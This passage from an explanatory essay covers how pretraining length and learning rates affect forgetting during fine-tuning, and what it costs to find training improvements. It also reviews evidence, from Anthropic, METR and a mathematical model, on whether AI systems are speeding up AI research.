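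In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute more of the problem to how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which lets the model settle into a state where small changes to its parameters greatly affect its output. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting jumped exactly when the developers began lowering the learning rate.

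This suggests that the lower rate is the cause, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it. The lower rate also can't easily explain all of the earlier results. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every one of their experiments on small models, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile.

It is hard to tell how close the leading models are to being overtrained. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 for each of its 1.04 trillion parameters. But it uses only 32 billion parameters on any one token, which makes the ratio about 484 if only those are counted. None of these experiments shows which ratio matters for a mixture-of-experts model. Both are well below the ratio of roughly 2,500 at which overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B, so overtraining is probably a bigger problem for small models that developers train for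 a very long time to make them cheap to run.

### How much forgetting is avoidable

Springer and colleagues chose each learning rate by its results on the new task alone, a common practice that can make forgetting look worse than it needs to be. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, with several learning rates and batch sizes. Gentler settings lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but kept its average score on older abilities 9.27 points higher. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so the loss is about one question. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gentler settings did better on the new task than the usual ones and caused almost no forgetting.

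Small steps have a cost, because the model needs more of them. Marek and colleagues found that halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same result, once the rate was already low. Their alternative is replay, which means reminding the model of old material while it learns the new:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × change in predictions on old text

A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly. The method works even without the original training data, because the model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only the marker that begins a document, it produced passages much like those in pretraining data. When they then trained the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, replaying these passages almost eliminated the forgetting.

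Bethune and colleagues got a similar benefit by making 1 percent of the new training data ordinary pretraining text. By their formula, this helps the smallest model far more, lowering the rise in loss in the example above from 0.68 to 0.22, compared with 0.11 to 0.07 for the largest.

Adjusting fewer parameters isn't a reliable substitute, and it isn't always safe. Marek and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. On a model with 205 million parameters, LoRA learned less than ordinary tuning and forgot more. This doesn't contradict Lester and colleagues, who found that such methods work best on large models.

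Larger models therefore seem somewhat easier to change without damage, at least when the amount of pretraining per parameter stays the same. But Marek and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

### The cost of finding a change that works

These precautions take little computing once a developer knows the right settings. Finding them means trying several combinations and testing the old abilities as well as the new one each time. The same is true of improvements in general:

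cost of finding an improvement = number of attempts × cost of each attempt

In the nanoGPT speedrun, djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen ideas and set a record with one. At $24 an hour for eight H100s, 24 runs of 81 seconds cost about $13. If each idea needed a run as large as GPT-3's, at the half a million dollars estimated earlier, the search would cost $12 million. Only a small part of either total would go to the successful run.

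Developers avoid most of this expense by testing ideas on small models. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. But among the improvements that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. Published work may also leave out many failed attempts, so finding improvements probably takes more compute than the paper estimated.

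Spending at OpenAI suggests the same. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, but also for other work such as training unreleased models, so not all of it was spent on finding improvements. Still, the estimate shows that the cost of a final training run, the number people usually quote, leaves out most of the computing behind a new model.

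OpenAI's staff also grew quickly. *The New York Times* reported in September 2024 that the company had more than 1,700 employees, and that 80 percent of them had joined since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of them worked on products or sales rather than research. Still, if improvements had become much easier to find, a company could have kept up its pace without expanding so fast. Rapid hiring fits better with the view that progress takes more and more effort, though it could also mean that OpenAI was pursuing more projects at once.

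Small tests help only if they predict results in a large model. Some of the savings from new training methods grow or shrink with scale, and METR notes that developers may be unable to measure how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on training. A developer can reduce the risk by testing at a series of increasing sizes and dropping the ideas that stop working. But if the last test of each idea needs 1 percent of the compute of the final run, a hundred such tests use as much compute as the final run, and each test needs more whenever the developer plans a larger model.

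The benefit also grows with the size of the final run. Cutting compute by 10 percent saves $100,000 on a $1 million run and $100 million on a $1 billion run. A larger budget therefore makes the search for improvements far more worthwhile if cheap tests are enough. But if tests have to grow in proportion to the final run, their cost rises as fast as the savings, and larger models are no easier to improve per dollar. How large the tests must be depends on the method. For example, a short test on any chip can measure how much time rounding numbers to fewer bits saves, but the effect of rounding on learning may appear only late in a long run.

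### Do models make their successors easier to improve?

AI systems could change the cost of finding improvements by doing the research themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. People supervised the work that Claude led. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

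The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, Claude did its part instantly, and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 percent as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work and wait for experiments to finish.

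In July 2026, METR reviewed the wider evidence on whether AI is helping AI research and found problems with every kind. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the estimate in a METR survey was about two times, and both reports advised caution. Anthropic also said that Mythos had increased the amount of code it merged eightfold, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Successful examples of AI research are more likely than failures to become public. Faster growth in the abilities of new models could mean that AI is helping, but more people and compute could also cause it, and the growth appears only after the work is done.

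METR therefore proposed a more direct measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this measure on the nanoGPT speedrun. From interviews with two regular contributors, it estimated that cutting the training time by 1 percent takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the time would take about 69 such steps and cost roughly $165,000.

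The effort behind each successful contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025, which surprised METR because the easiest ideas should be found first. This is modest evidence that improvements to small models haven't become much harder to find, although it relies on two people's recollections and an AI model's rough estimates.

METR then had six agents work on the record from March 2026, at a total cost of more than $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation between runs and disappeared when METR repeated the tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR put the horizons at no more than about $3,000, slightly more than the estimated human cost of a single 1 percent gain. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's software used the chips inefficiently.

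These results suggest that agents could make useful small improvements on their own by mid-2026, but could not replace the people working on the problem. The results may understate what AI adds, because METR didn't test people and agents working together, and developers have released stronger models since. But they may overstate how much agents could improve a frontier model, because a speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes to check.

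Researchers also disagree about whether AI research could eventually speed itself up without more chips or people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a mathematical model in which this requires two kinds of progress. AI systems have to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. They also have to do more work with the same compute, or a fixed number of chips will be spread over more and more tasks.

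Tadepalli estimates that each time total research effort doubles, the range of tasks doubles 3.45 times and efficiency doubles 1.07 times. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both numbers are above 1. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of simulations.

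That figure is better read as a sign of how little is known than as a forecast. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, which Byrnes, Amodei and Ho disagree about. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The model also counts the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need to test their ideas. If improving large models requires large experiments, that omission could matter more than how clever the researchers are.
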